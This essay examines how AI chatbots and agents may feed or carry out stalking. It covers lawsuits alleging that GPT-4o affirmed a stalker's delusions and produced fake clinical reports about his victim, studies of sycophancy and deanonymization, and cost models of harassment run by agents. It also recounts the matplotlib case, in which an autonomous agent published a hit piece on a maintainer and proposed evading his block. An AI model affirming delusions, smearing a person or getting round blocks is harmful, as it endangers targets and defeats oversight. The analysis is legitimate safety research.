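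According to Doe, the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used GPT-4o heavily for months and became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. When nobody in medicine took the cure seriously, the chatbot's replies suggested that powerful people were watching him and that helicopters near his home were surveillance. He also used it to discuss their break-up. Doe alleges that its answers described her worry about him as manipulation and excused his insults as a "strategic move" that would spare them both distress.

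In July 2025 she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied by e-mail that he had asked the chatbot what such a professional would need to know, and had concluded that he had never met anyone qualified. He wrote that ChatGPT now scored him as "a level 10 in sanity", and added, "It did what no person did: it listened." This e-mail is the strongest evidence in the complaint because the words are his own.

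He also wrote that the chatbot used to tell him he was metabolically broken, and that its answers changed through thousands of hours of consistent input. If that is even roughly true, the chatbot disagreed with him at first, and he kept at it until it agreed. He then treated its agreement as an independent verdict, although his own persistence had produced it. The e-mail also shows that he took Doe's suggestion, which might have led him to a doctor, to the chatbot as another question.

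Doe alleges that ChatGPT then generated dozens of reports about her in the style of clinical assessments. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. Another rated her on twelve dimensions of behaviour, and several cited a referencing style that does not exist. He sent such reports to her family, friends and professional contacts. The reports may also have affected him, because they presented his own accusations back to him as findings with numerical scores.

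Doe also alleges that in August 2025 an automated OpenAI system deactivated the man's account over activity related to mass-casualty weapons. An employee reviewed the account and restored it one or two days later (the complaint gives both). The account allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was stalking. On 13 November Doe reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing further.

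Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but he was due for release after what Doe calls a procedural failure by the state.

Four days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he also gave the company until 17 April to hand the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. Doe had asked for more, including steps to stop the man opening new accounts and a warning to her if he tried to return. OpenAI had agreed to the block but refused the rest, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI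 claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. The emergency order does not decide whether the allegations are true. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that the man was not a party to the case and so could not argue for his own freedom of speech.

OpenAI's first public response did not address what its model had written about Doe. In a statement in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts. The spokesperson added that OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians and had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress, calms conversations and directs people to help. OpenAI also said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation.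 That is hard to reconcile with the report Doe says she made in November, unless the company meant something narrower, such as the man's coming release.

### The Soelberg killing and other cases

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in Connecticut. Mother Jones describes what appears to be the first lawsuit to claim that ChatGPT encouraged a murder. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot reinforced Soelberg's paranoid beliefs, including that his mother had tried to poison him, and that one reply called the supposed poisoning attempt a "betrayal". A friend might have asked him why he believed this, or phoned his mother. Of the main cases, this one comes closest to a pure delusion about one particular person, although the killing did not follow a stalking campaign.

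No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to the two deaths. On 13 April 2026, in a procedural ruling, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a lawsuit on behalf of Soelberg's own estate continue. OpenAI had asked him to dismiss it because the family was also suing in a California state court. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he held that the state case would not resolve all of the claims.

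Conversations with a chatbot can also alert the authorities to a threat. In a Florida case, Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst at Goldman Sachs, used ChatGPT to plan the killing of his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, he reached a plea agreement in August 2026 on charges that included threats to kill or injure. Whatever the conversations did to his state of mind, they exposed thoughts that might have gone unnoticed if he had kept them in a paper diary.

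By February 2026, the technology site Futurism had identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person and domestic abuse, harassment or stalking followed (Harrison Dupré, *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*).

### What threat assessors report

Some practitioners believe they are seeing a new pattern, which Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, calls "facilitated fixation". She told Mother Jones that vulnerable people who want validation for how they feel now have tools that also help them research weapons, avoid surveillance and make a plan within minutes. Ringrose was talking about violence in general, and her phrase covers two effects that may not occur together. A chatbot could make someone surer of a grievance without helping them act on it, or give practical help to someone who was already sure.

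Mother Jones interviewed five threat assessment leaders in the United States and Canada, most of whom spoke anonymously. One, who has psychiatric expertise, described about half a dozen recent cases, most of them involving possible violence at a workplace. He said chatbots collect details from what a person types, reflect the person's thoughts back, and can be very good at "the care and feeding of a delusion". He also thought that getting technical information gave insecure people a feeling of power. If a chatbot can give resentful stalkers some of that feeling, which they otherwise get from a victim's distress, the stalkers may depend less on the victim's reaction.

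The practitioners are experienced, but outsiders can't examine the cases they describe. They also see only cases that alarmed somebody enough to call them in, so they may notice a new pattern early but can't reliably judge how common it is. One cautioned that individual examples do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences.

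### Testing the causal claim

Chatbots are now so common that many stalkers would use them even if chatbots had no effect on stalking. If each of the roughly 3.4 million Americans stalked in 2019 had a different stalker, and one stalker in ten regularly used a chatbot, 340,000 stalkers would have a chatbot history by coincidence. Ten cases in the press are few by comparison, and reporters found them because the chatbot was part of the story. The reports show that such cases exist, but not whether chatbots make stalking more common. The small number isn't evidence against an effect either, since most chat histories never become public.

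The people in the best-known cases also had other reasons to behave as they did. Dadig's lawyer said he was manic. Doe's stalker was a rejected former partner, and long before chatbots, former partners tended to be more persistent and violent than other stalkers.

Fixation may also increase chatbot use. Someone whose fixation is getting worse has more to talk about and fewer friends willing to listen, so he will probably spend more time with a chatbot. Heavy use would then be correlated with severe fixation even if chatbots had no effect on fixation. A survey that found more stalking among heavy users would therefore not show that chatbots strengthen fixation unless it had also measured how fixated people were before they started using them.

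Studies of chat transcripts can at least show what chatbots contribute to the conversations. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* (2026) describes research by Jared Moore and colleagues, who read transcripts of 19 conversations. They repeatedly found that when a user put forward a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, the model responded with affirmation and warmth, sometimes helping to build up the idea and explaining away evidence against it. The consequences included ruined relationships and careers, and one participant died by suicide. The transcripts show the mechanism that Doe alleges in other people's chats. But 19 conversations can't show how many users have such an experience, or what would have happened to these 19 people without a chatbot.

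Researchers can also test the models directly, without users. Vie McCoy, a researcher at Morpheus Systems, gave dozens of models prompts that suggested delusional or mystical thinking. GPT-4o, the model in the Doe case, affirmed the beliefs in 68% of her tests, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about newer models, but it makes Doe's description of GPT-4o's replies more believable.

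A fixated user can also ask more than once, which a single test does not capture. If a model affirms a belief with probability $q$ each time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one affirmation in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

At McCoy's rate of 68%, three attempts give a 97% chance of at least one reply that affirms the belief. With a much better model that affirmed it only 5% of the time, fifty attempts would still give a 92% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. A well-trained model may refuse consistently, while one with a memory may drift towards whatever the user keeps repeating, as Doe's stalker said his did. Either way, a model's average behaviour is a poor guide to what the most persistent users will get out of it. Confirmation bias makes this worse, since an aggrieved person is likely to remember the one reply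 that agreed and forget the rest. A brother would also remember being asked the same question before, whereas a chatbot without a memory would not.

Clinicians are trying to work out who is most at risk. *Understanding or undermining?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science*, draws on theory and early studies to suggest how chatbots may subtly reinforce symptoms in people with psychiatric conditions who use them unsupervised. The three drivers suggest that such people would need different things from a chatbot. Contradiction might help a man with an overvalued belief, while a man with an obsession might do better if the chatbot gave him no further answers on the subject. A deluded man would probably need a doctor whatever the chatbot writes.

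Chatbots might also reduce stalking in some cases. A man might vent his rage to a chatbot instead of calling his former wife, and some chatbot users report psychological benefits. A few intimacy-seeking stalkers might settle for a chatbot's attention. Such successes would never reach a court or a newspaper, so public cases do not indicate how common they are.

Doe has the reports, and her stalker probably could not have produced dozens of them so quickly without a language model. A chatbot also plausibly hardened his beliefs, and his July e-mail supports this. None of the cases provides good evidence that a chatbot created a fixation in someone who would otherwise not have had one.

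Chat logs are dated, so they could help show whether a chatbot introduced an accusation or repeated it. If Doe's stalker called her a manipulator before ChatGPT did, the model was repeating his accusation. If the word first appeared in a reply and he then adopted it, her case would be much stronger. Chat logs can also be matched by date with police reports, telephone records and hospital admissions. Doing this for many stalkers, including those whose chatbot disagreed with them, could show whether harassment tends to increase in the days after an affirming conversation.

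## Which parts of a harassment campaign AI agents can take over

To harass somebody for months, a stalker has to research the target, write messages to or about them, get the messages seen, answer replies, come back after a block, and keep going through weeks when nothing happens. AI systems can already do the research and the writing, and can hold a conversation for days. There is less evidence that they can get around a block or run a campaign unattended for months. Much of what is known comes from privacy experiments, fraud, and tests of AI on software tasks, because direct evidence on stalking is still mostly single cases.

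### Finding out about the target

The evidence is strongest for researching the target. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent with web search could work out who was behind an online profile. They took the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) from what remained, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

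These people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

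Lermen and colleagues stress that the agent used the same clues as a skilled investigator would, so it mainly lowers the cost of identifying someone. This matters most to people who rely on a pseudonym, such as an anonymous reviewer or a woman who has left a violent partner and still posts in a support forum under another name. Many more people might pay $4 to unmask one of them than the few who would have spent a day doing it.

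About one in ten names the agent gave for the Hacker News users was wrong. A careful investigator would check a name before acting on it, but a man who already believes that a rival wrote the bad review may accept the first name that fits and harass a stranger.

If the stalker already knows the target's name, the most useful facts are an address and a telephone number. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Violent Stalker, Court Documents Allege* that Futurism's reporters found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave accurate home addresses for people who were not public figures. Some addresses were wrong, but Grok often added unrequested details, including e-mail addresses and where relatives lived. Developers can change such behaviour quickly, so Grok may no longer do this.

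### Writing, making contact and answering replies

AI-generated text now costs almost nothing. AI developers charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two models OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). At that price, writing forty 2,000-word letters would cost about a dollar.

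Conversation is harder to automate than letter-writing, and the best test of whether AI agents can sustain it comes from research on fraud. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend someone by text message over weeks before talking them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent kept track of earlier conversations, stayed offline at night, and tried to restart the conversation after a long silence.

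On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

The sample is small, and the partners recommended different apps, which could explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so practised fraudsters might have done better. A bigger problem with applying the result to stalking is that the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a stalking victim wants the messages to stop. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a harasser writes to people who have no reason yet to be suspicious, such as the victim's colleagues or strangers online.

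Criminals had not automated as much as the experiment did. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

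Cost has since become less of an obstacle. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that the models OpenAI released in September 2026 cost at most half as much as their predecessors. Cost was never much of an obstacle for a lone stalker, because his alternative to paying for an agent is to do the work himself.

### James Florence's chatbots

James Florence Jr., an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, used chatbots to carry out part of a stalking campaign. He admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), so they are better established than the allegations in Doe's lawsuit against OpenAI. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he created at least three chatbots on two platforms, using one woman's name, pictures and personal details. Other users could talk to the chatbots, and if someone asked where she lived,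 a chatbot could give her real home address and invite that person over.

Florence had impersonated the same woman long before he had chatbots. In late 2017 he posted an advertisement in her name in the casual-sex section of Craigslist. Somebody has to answer the replies to such an advertisement to keep up the pretence, and the chatbots could answer any number of strangers while Florence was asleep or at work. They were not agents, since they waited for a stranger to write first. But although software cannot go to the victim's door, the chatbots could send a stranger there.

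The chatbots were a small part of what Florence did. Their use in the agreed statement involved one woman and lasted less than a year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, he stalked more than a dozen women he knew, from as early as 2008. He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, broke into the women's accounts and published thousands of fake sexual images of them. He also set up alerts for changes to victims' online biographies, which didn't require AI.

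The case is good evidence that a stalker can automate impersonation, but it provides little information about how much harm the automation added. The woman received dozens of distressing texts, e-mails and calls from strangers, the last of them in August 2024. However, Florence had also published her address, telephone number and e-mail addresses on open websites in 2023, so it is unclear how many of the strangers had talked to a chatbot.

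### Returning after a block and keeping going

The most-quoted measure of what agents can do on their own comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models are improving fast at work relevant to AI research and are getting harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The tasks used for that chart were largely software work with checkable answers.

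METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run. A score of 16 hours, the most that METR could measure reliably with its earlier set of tasks, therefore doesn't mean that an agent built on the model has to stop harassing somebody after 16 hours. METR adds that a thousand one-hour problems in a row are still a one-hour task, done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, sending someone an insult every day for a year is a task of a few minutes, done 365 times. Older models could already write the insult, and ordinary scheduling software can repeat the task.

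Harassment also tolerates errors that would ruin a piece of software. An agent that sends its daily message 98% of the time has only about a 55% chance ($0.98^{30}$) of going 30 days without a miss, but a harasser doesn't need an unbroken run. If the agent misses one day, it can write the next, and a clumsy message may frighten the victim as much as a polished one.

A campaign that changes tactics would be harder to automate. The agent would have to recognise that nobody believed an accusation, for example, or choose which of the victim's colleagues to approach next. Models are still weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. A harasser would accept worse work, however, and can make the occasional decision himself.

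There is little evidence on how well agents can return after a block. Opening a new account usually means using visual web pages, and models have been much worse at that than at working with text. In January, METR (2026) noted that the tasks models could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software. If that ratio still held, a model that could manage software tasks that take a person 16 hours would manage only visual tasks that take about 10 to 24 minutes. Opening an account takes a person less time than that, so the main obstacles are probably platforms' checks on new users.

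Those checks add expense as well as effort for a harasser. Scam workers described profiles set up with bought identities at $70 to $100 each, far more than a month of an agent's writing would cost. But a determined person can manage without buying identities. Florence created at least seven Reddit accounts in one victim's name within eleven months, apparently by hand.

Some harassment continues without a person or an agent sustaining it. Florence had been in custody since September 2024, but some of his impersonation accounts were still online in February 2025. When a judge sentenced him that July, many of his victims were still hearing from strangers who had seen his posts. An agent would add new material to what is already online. The longest conversation in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues lasted a week, so the claim that an agent could keep one going for a year is an extrapolation,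 although a fairly safe one for messages that need no reply.

### A simple model of when a campaign stops

Whether cheap labour makes campaigns longer depends on why people stop. The model below is an inference, and its behavioural numbers are invented. It assumes that a stalker continues as long as the reward of another month is greater than the cost:

$$R > w\,h + m + q\,S$$

Here $R$ is what the month is worth to the stalker, $h$ is the hours it takes, $w$ is the value he places on an hour of his time, $m$ is the money he spends, $q$ is the chance of punishment as he sees it, and $S$ is what he would pay to avoid that punishment.

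Suppose a man sends his target one message a day by hand, and spends 20 minutes a day looking up what the target has been doing, writing the message and checking for an answer. That comes to ten hours a month. If he values his time at $10 an hour, those hours cost him $100.

Suppose an agent does the same work using GPT-6.2 Sol. Each day it makes five web searches, reads 50,000 tokens of search results and earlier messages, and writes 2,000 tokens. The reading costs 10 cents and the writing 2 cents. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists a thousand web searches at $10, so the searches add 5 cents, for a total of 17 cents a day.

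| Cost of one month | By hand | By agent |
|---|---|---|
| The stalker's time | 10 hours | half an hour |
| Value of that time | $100 | $5 |
| Money | $0 | $5.10 |
| Total, leaving out the risk of punishment | $100 | $10.10 |

Setting up the agent might take another three hours, a one-time cost of $30. The example also assumes that the model carries out the requests and that nobody closes the account.

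Nearly all of the saving is time. Switching from Sol to GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model that OpenAI sells at a twentieth of the price, would cut the monthly bill from $5.10 to $1.68, which would hardly affect anybody's decision. Further price cuts therefore matter little to someone who sends one message a day. They matter more at high volume, since a hundred such messages a day would cost $510 a month with Sol and $168 with Luna.

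In this example, an agent changes the outcome only if a month of harassment is worth between about $10 and $100 to the stalker. Someone who values it at $500 will continue by hand, while someone who values it at $5 will stop, or never start, even with an agent. Agents could therefore create new campaigns as well as lengthen existing ones, because some people are angry enough to spend half an hour a month on harassment but not ten hours.

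Rewards also fade. If the reward starts at $R_0$ and halves every $\tau$ months, a campaign with a constant monthly cost $C$ lasts

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{R_0}{C}$$

Suppose the reward starts at $400 a month and halves every three months. The man stops after six months if he harasses by hand, but continues for about 16 if he uses an agent. The extra ten months depend on how fast the reward fades and on the ratio between the cost of harassing by hand and the cost of using an agent, not on how strongly he felt at the start.

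Fear of punishment greatly reduces the difference. In the United States, cyberstalking carries up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*. If the man thinks he has a 1% chance of conviction each month, and would pay $20,000 to avoid it, the risk adds $200 to both columns. The totals become $300 without the agent and $210 with it, and the agent prolongs his campaign by about a month and a half instead of ten months. Once labour is nearly free, the risk of being caught makes up almost the whole cost of harassing someone. Stalkers who believe that an agent hides them would expect to save more, but they may be wrong, since developers may keep records of what the agent did.

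Blocking the agent can also make a campaign more expensive. If the target blocks it once a week and each new profile costs $70, the monthly cost rises from $10 to about $290. This applies only where platforms make new accounts expensive, and most e-mail accounts are free.

The model leaves out inertia, which probably prolongs campaigns run by agents. A man who writes his own messages ends the campaign just by stopping, but an agent keeps going until he switches it off or lets the payment lapse. Some campaigns might therefore continue after their operators have lost interest.

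### Which stalkers would gain most

On this model, agents should most prolong campaigns that people now abandon because the pursuit is no longer worth the effort. Incompetent suitors get little satisfaction from the pursuit and usually give up early, and those most likely to continue longer with an agent are the ones who already pursue people by message. Much of what incompetent suitors do is in person, and the brief cases in the Australian survey consisted mostly of approaches and following, which an agent can't do for them. Even if writing messages took no effort, many of those cases would be as short as they are now.

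Resentful stalkers should gain more, because their reward is the effect on the victim. If a man wants his former surgeon to lose patients, a damaging web page serves him equally well whether he spent a weekend on it or a minute. An agent could also check every day for signs that the attack was working, such as a deleted profile or a public denial, and report them to him. That would increase his reward as well as reduce his effort. In the matplotlib case, an agent researched and published an attack on a volunteer, so the basic task is feasible.

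Querulants are also more likely to get a response, because an ombudsman or a court usually has to read and answer a complaint, while a victim can ignore a letter. At Sol's price, a model can write a 2,000-word complaint for about three cents, while an official may need an hour to deal with it. The querulant still has to pay filing fees and spend time on hearings. This too is an inference from the price of text and what clinicians know about querulants, not a measurement of what courts receive.

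An agent may add little for people who value the contact itself. Intimacy seekers who write to an actress every night experience the writing as part of a relationship, and if software wrote the letters, they would lose the part they enjoy. They might still ask a chatbot to improve their letters.

Whether rejected stalkers would delegate to an agent could depend on their motive. A man who telephones his former wife to plead with her wants to hear her voice, and no agent can do that for him. If he later gives up on reconciliation and wants revenge, his reward becomes more like that of a resentful stalker, and delegation starts to make sense. Predatory stalkers avoid alerting the victim, so automated messages would defeat their purpose, but they could still use an agent to help find out where she lives and when she is out.

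### Reasons for doubt

The most fixated people have always found time to harass their targets. Between December 2021 and July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, James Catalano of Fresno sent hundreds of messages to the father of a girl murdered in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fresno Man Sentenced to Prison for Cyberstalking*. The department also reported that Byron Cardozo began an 18-month campaign against a former schoolmate in February 2017, shortly after she published an essay about a traumatic experience. Florence had been stalking women for about 15 years when he made his first known chatbot.

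The cost model supports this objection. Fixated people have often lost their jobs and friends, so an hour may be worth almost nothing to them. If $w$ is zero, the month by hand costs nothing, while the agent costs $5.10. But prosecutors' press releases can't show how typical such people are, because the releases describe campaigns that went on long enough to reach a court and leave out people who sent a few messages and lost interest.

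Former partners, who persist longest and are the most dangerous group, also need little help with research. They usually know the victim's address, employer, family and habits, and sometimes her passwords. They would learn nothing new from an agent that can find a stranger's home for $4, unless the victim has moved or changed her name.

Delegation may also take away what the stalker enjoys. Resentful stalkers like a sense of power, and some of it may come from harassing the victim personally. Florence's behaviour fits this to some extent. He let software talk to strangers, but between 2018 and 2024 he made about 1,100 Google searches combining one victim's name with mostly sexual terms. Nobody needs to search that often to learn something, so he presumably got some gratification from it. However, he is a single case, and he was pursuing sexual gratification rather than a grievance.

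These objections are strongest for the people threat assessors worry about most, who would have continued without agents, and weaker for the much larger number of people with a moderate grievance and a job. Agents could therefore leave the most dangerous cases largely unchanged but lead to many more long campaigns by people who would once have given up.

### What data would decide it

Comparing stalkers who use agents with stalkers who don't would mislead, because those with longer campaigns have more time to adopt an agent. Researchers would need to compare the same person's behaviour before and after he started using one.

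Repeated surveys of victims could test whether AI agents prolong harassment by saving the stalker time, without identifying any agents. If they do, the share of campaigns that end each month should fall, mainly among those that consist only of messages. Campaigns that involve following or visits should change much less, since they still take the stalker's own time. A similar fall in both groups would point to some other cause, such as weaker policing. In the Australian survey from before chatbots, about 13% of the cases still going on ended each month between the first month and the sixth. A fall to 9% would lengthen the typical remaining duration from five months to more than seven.

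Records of how often operators check on their agents would help show whether stalkers still get satisfaction from harassment they delegate. An operator who reads every message and reply is still getting something from the contact, and the agent mainly saves him typing. If operators start an agent and seldom check on it, the idea that stalkers need to do the work themselves would be much less plausible. Developers and platforms hold most of these records and could count such cases without publishing anyone's conversations.

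## The matplotlib case, in which an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer

The fullest public account of an AI agent attacking a private individual comes from the target, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and users download it about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, Shambaugh rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an article denouncing him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three follow-up posts, Shambaugh describes what the agent did and tries to establish whether anybody told it to.

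### From rejected code to an apology

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a user's computer and lets it work there unattended. On 10 February it sent matplotlib a change to three files. In its tests, the change cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. Shambaugh had found this possible improvement himself, and had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken, because he wanted a beginner to have it as practice. The project also requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code. Shambaugh closed the request with a short note saying that the task was for human contributors.

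The agent published its article 30 to 40 minutes later, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026). The article was about 1,100 words long and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". To write it, the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven accepted changes that made matplotlib faster. One of them gave a 25% speed-up, which the agent contrasted with its own 36% as proof of hypocrisy. The agent had also looked at his blog and hobby projects, and used them to argue that he was "better than this". It attributed the rejection to insecurity and called it prejudice. Shambaugh reports that the agent presented invented details as fact. The agent then posted a link to the article under the closed request.

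In a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent called the article a "counterattack" and listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The next steps it listed were to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent also suggested reopening the request from a different account, a common way to get around a block.

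Later on 11 February, the agent posted an apology that called its earlier response "inappropriate and personal". It kept offering code to other projects and, as far as Shambaugh could find, attacked nobody else. When he plotted its activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, he found an unbroken stretch of 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent had published the article eight hours into that stretch.

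The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the type of computer to be worth having, so they would have rejected the same code from a person. But Shambaugh estimates, without having counted, that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. On the original thread, where readers could see the whole exchange, the agent's comment drew 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down.

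The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, because its reporter had used an AI tool to extract quotations and had not checked them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site withdrew the article. Within days of the attack, Shambaugh had a second set of AI-written falsehoods to correct, although Ars Technica had not meant to harm him.

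### How the operator had set up the agent

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between several models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

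The agent had instructions to set its own reminders to look for bugs, propose fixes and respond to comments. It also had to blog frequently about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. Most of the operator's own messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". On this account, the agent already had a blog where it regularly wrote about its work and standing permission to answer critics, so it could publish an attack without further instructions.

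OpenClaw agents also read a personality file, called SOUL.md, at the start of each session. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and champion free speech. The instructions under the heading "Don't stand down" were not to let humans or other AI systems bully it when it was right. The file also included instructions not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

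The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and did not explain why. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologized to Shambaugh only if the experiment had "personally harmed" him. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

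### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent researched, wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval. In that scenario, either the operator wrote a combative personality file or the agent made the file combative through its own edits. Misspellings such as "ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some of the file's lines, while others read like AI text, and he suspects that both contributed. He gives 20% to the operator having ordered the attack or approved it as it happened, and 5% to a person having written the article or prompted a chatbot for it, with no agent involved.

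His evidence counts strongly against a human impostor. A person could not easily have kept up activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, or done the research and written two long posts so quickly. But it is much weaker at separating an agent that acted alone from one that received an order. The judgements in this table are inferences from the evidence he lists:

| Evidence | If the agent acted alone | If the operator ordered or approved it |
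|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of continuous activity | Expected | Equally expected |
| Research and long posts produced within hours | Expected | Equally expected |
| An apology and no further attacks | Fits | Odd for someone trying to provoke, but fits an operator alarmed by the reaction |
| The operator's denial and the published personality file | Fits | Also fits, since an anonymous operator could have invented both |
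| Six days before the operator came forward | Fits neglect or curiosity | Fits slightly better |

Although the agent worked through the night, its operator could still have sent it one message in the eighth hour. Shambaugh concedes this, and he has no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub. He puts the odds that the agent acted autonomously rather than under direction at nearly four to one. That estimate therefore depends heavily on the word of an anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their part, and on how likely one thinks an agent is to do this unprompted.

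Readers of the security writer Bruce Schneier raised the same problem in comments on his *Malicious AI* (2026). Daniel Feenberg wrote that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that the human was to blame in any case. Another reader thought one malicious man could have prompted everything, including the personality file. A third replied that people with experience of OpenClaw considered the autonomous version entirely possible. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case on 12 February, thought the agent was autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with a blog post, but noted that an operator could easily prompt a bot to do this while staying in full control.

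The sceptics had some precedent for doubting that Rathbun was an AI agent. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where much of the activity clearly came from people pretending to be agents. Shambaugh himself cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that put the human share at 54%. That might justify starting with a probability well above 5% that a person was posing as Rathbun, but people on Moltbook were performing for an audience, which is a less likely motive for Rathbun's mostly dull activity on GitHub.

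A reader of Shambaugh's fourth post, who signed herself Évelyne, offered the most interesting alternative explanation. She thought the article departed too sharply from the tone of the agent's other posts, and suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent. On her theory, a real person held the grievance, since an operator who identified with the character would have taken the rejection personally and could have used the agent to retaliate. She had no more access to the logs than anyone else.

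Shambaugh argues that the agent's degree of autonomy changes little, because personalised attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. This is a reasonable argument for regulating agents, but autonomy matters when judging whether he was in danger. An operator who ordered the attack would have a motive and could try again by other means, whereas an agent left unsupervised would stop once somebody switched it off.

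### A grievance held and a grievance imitated

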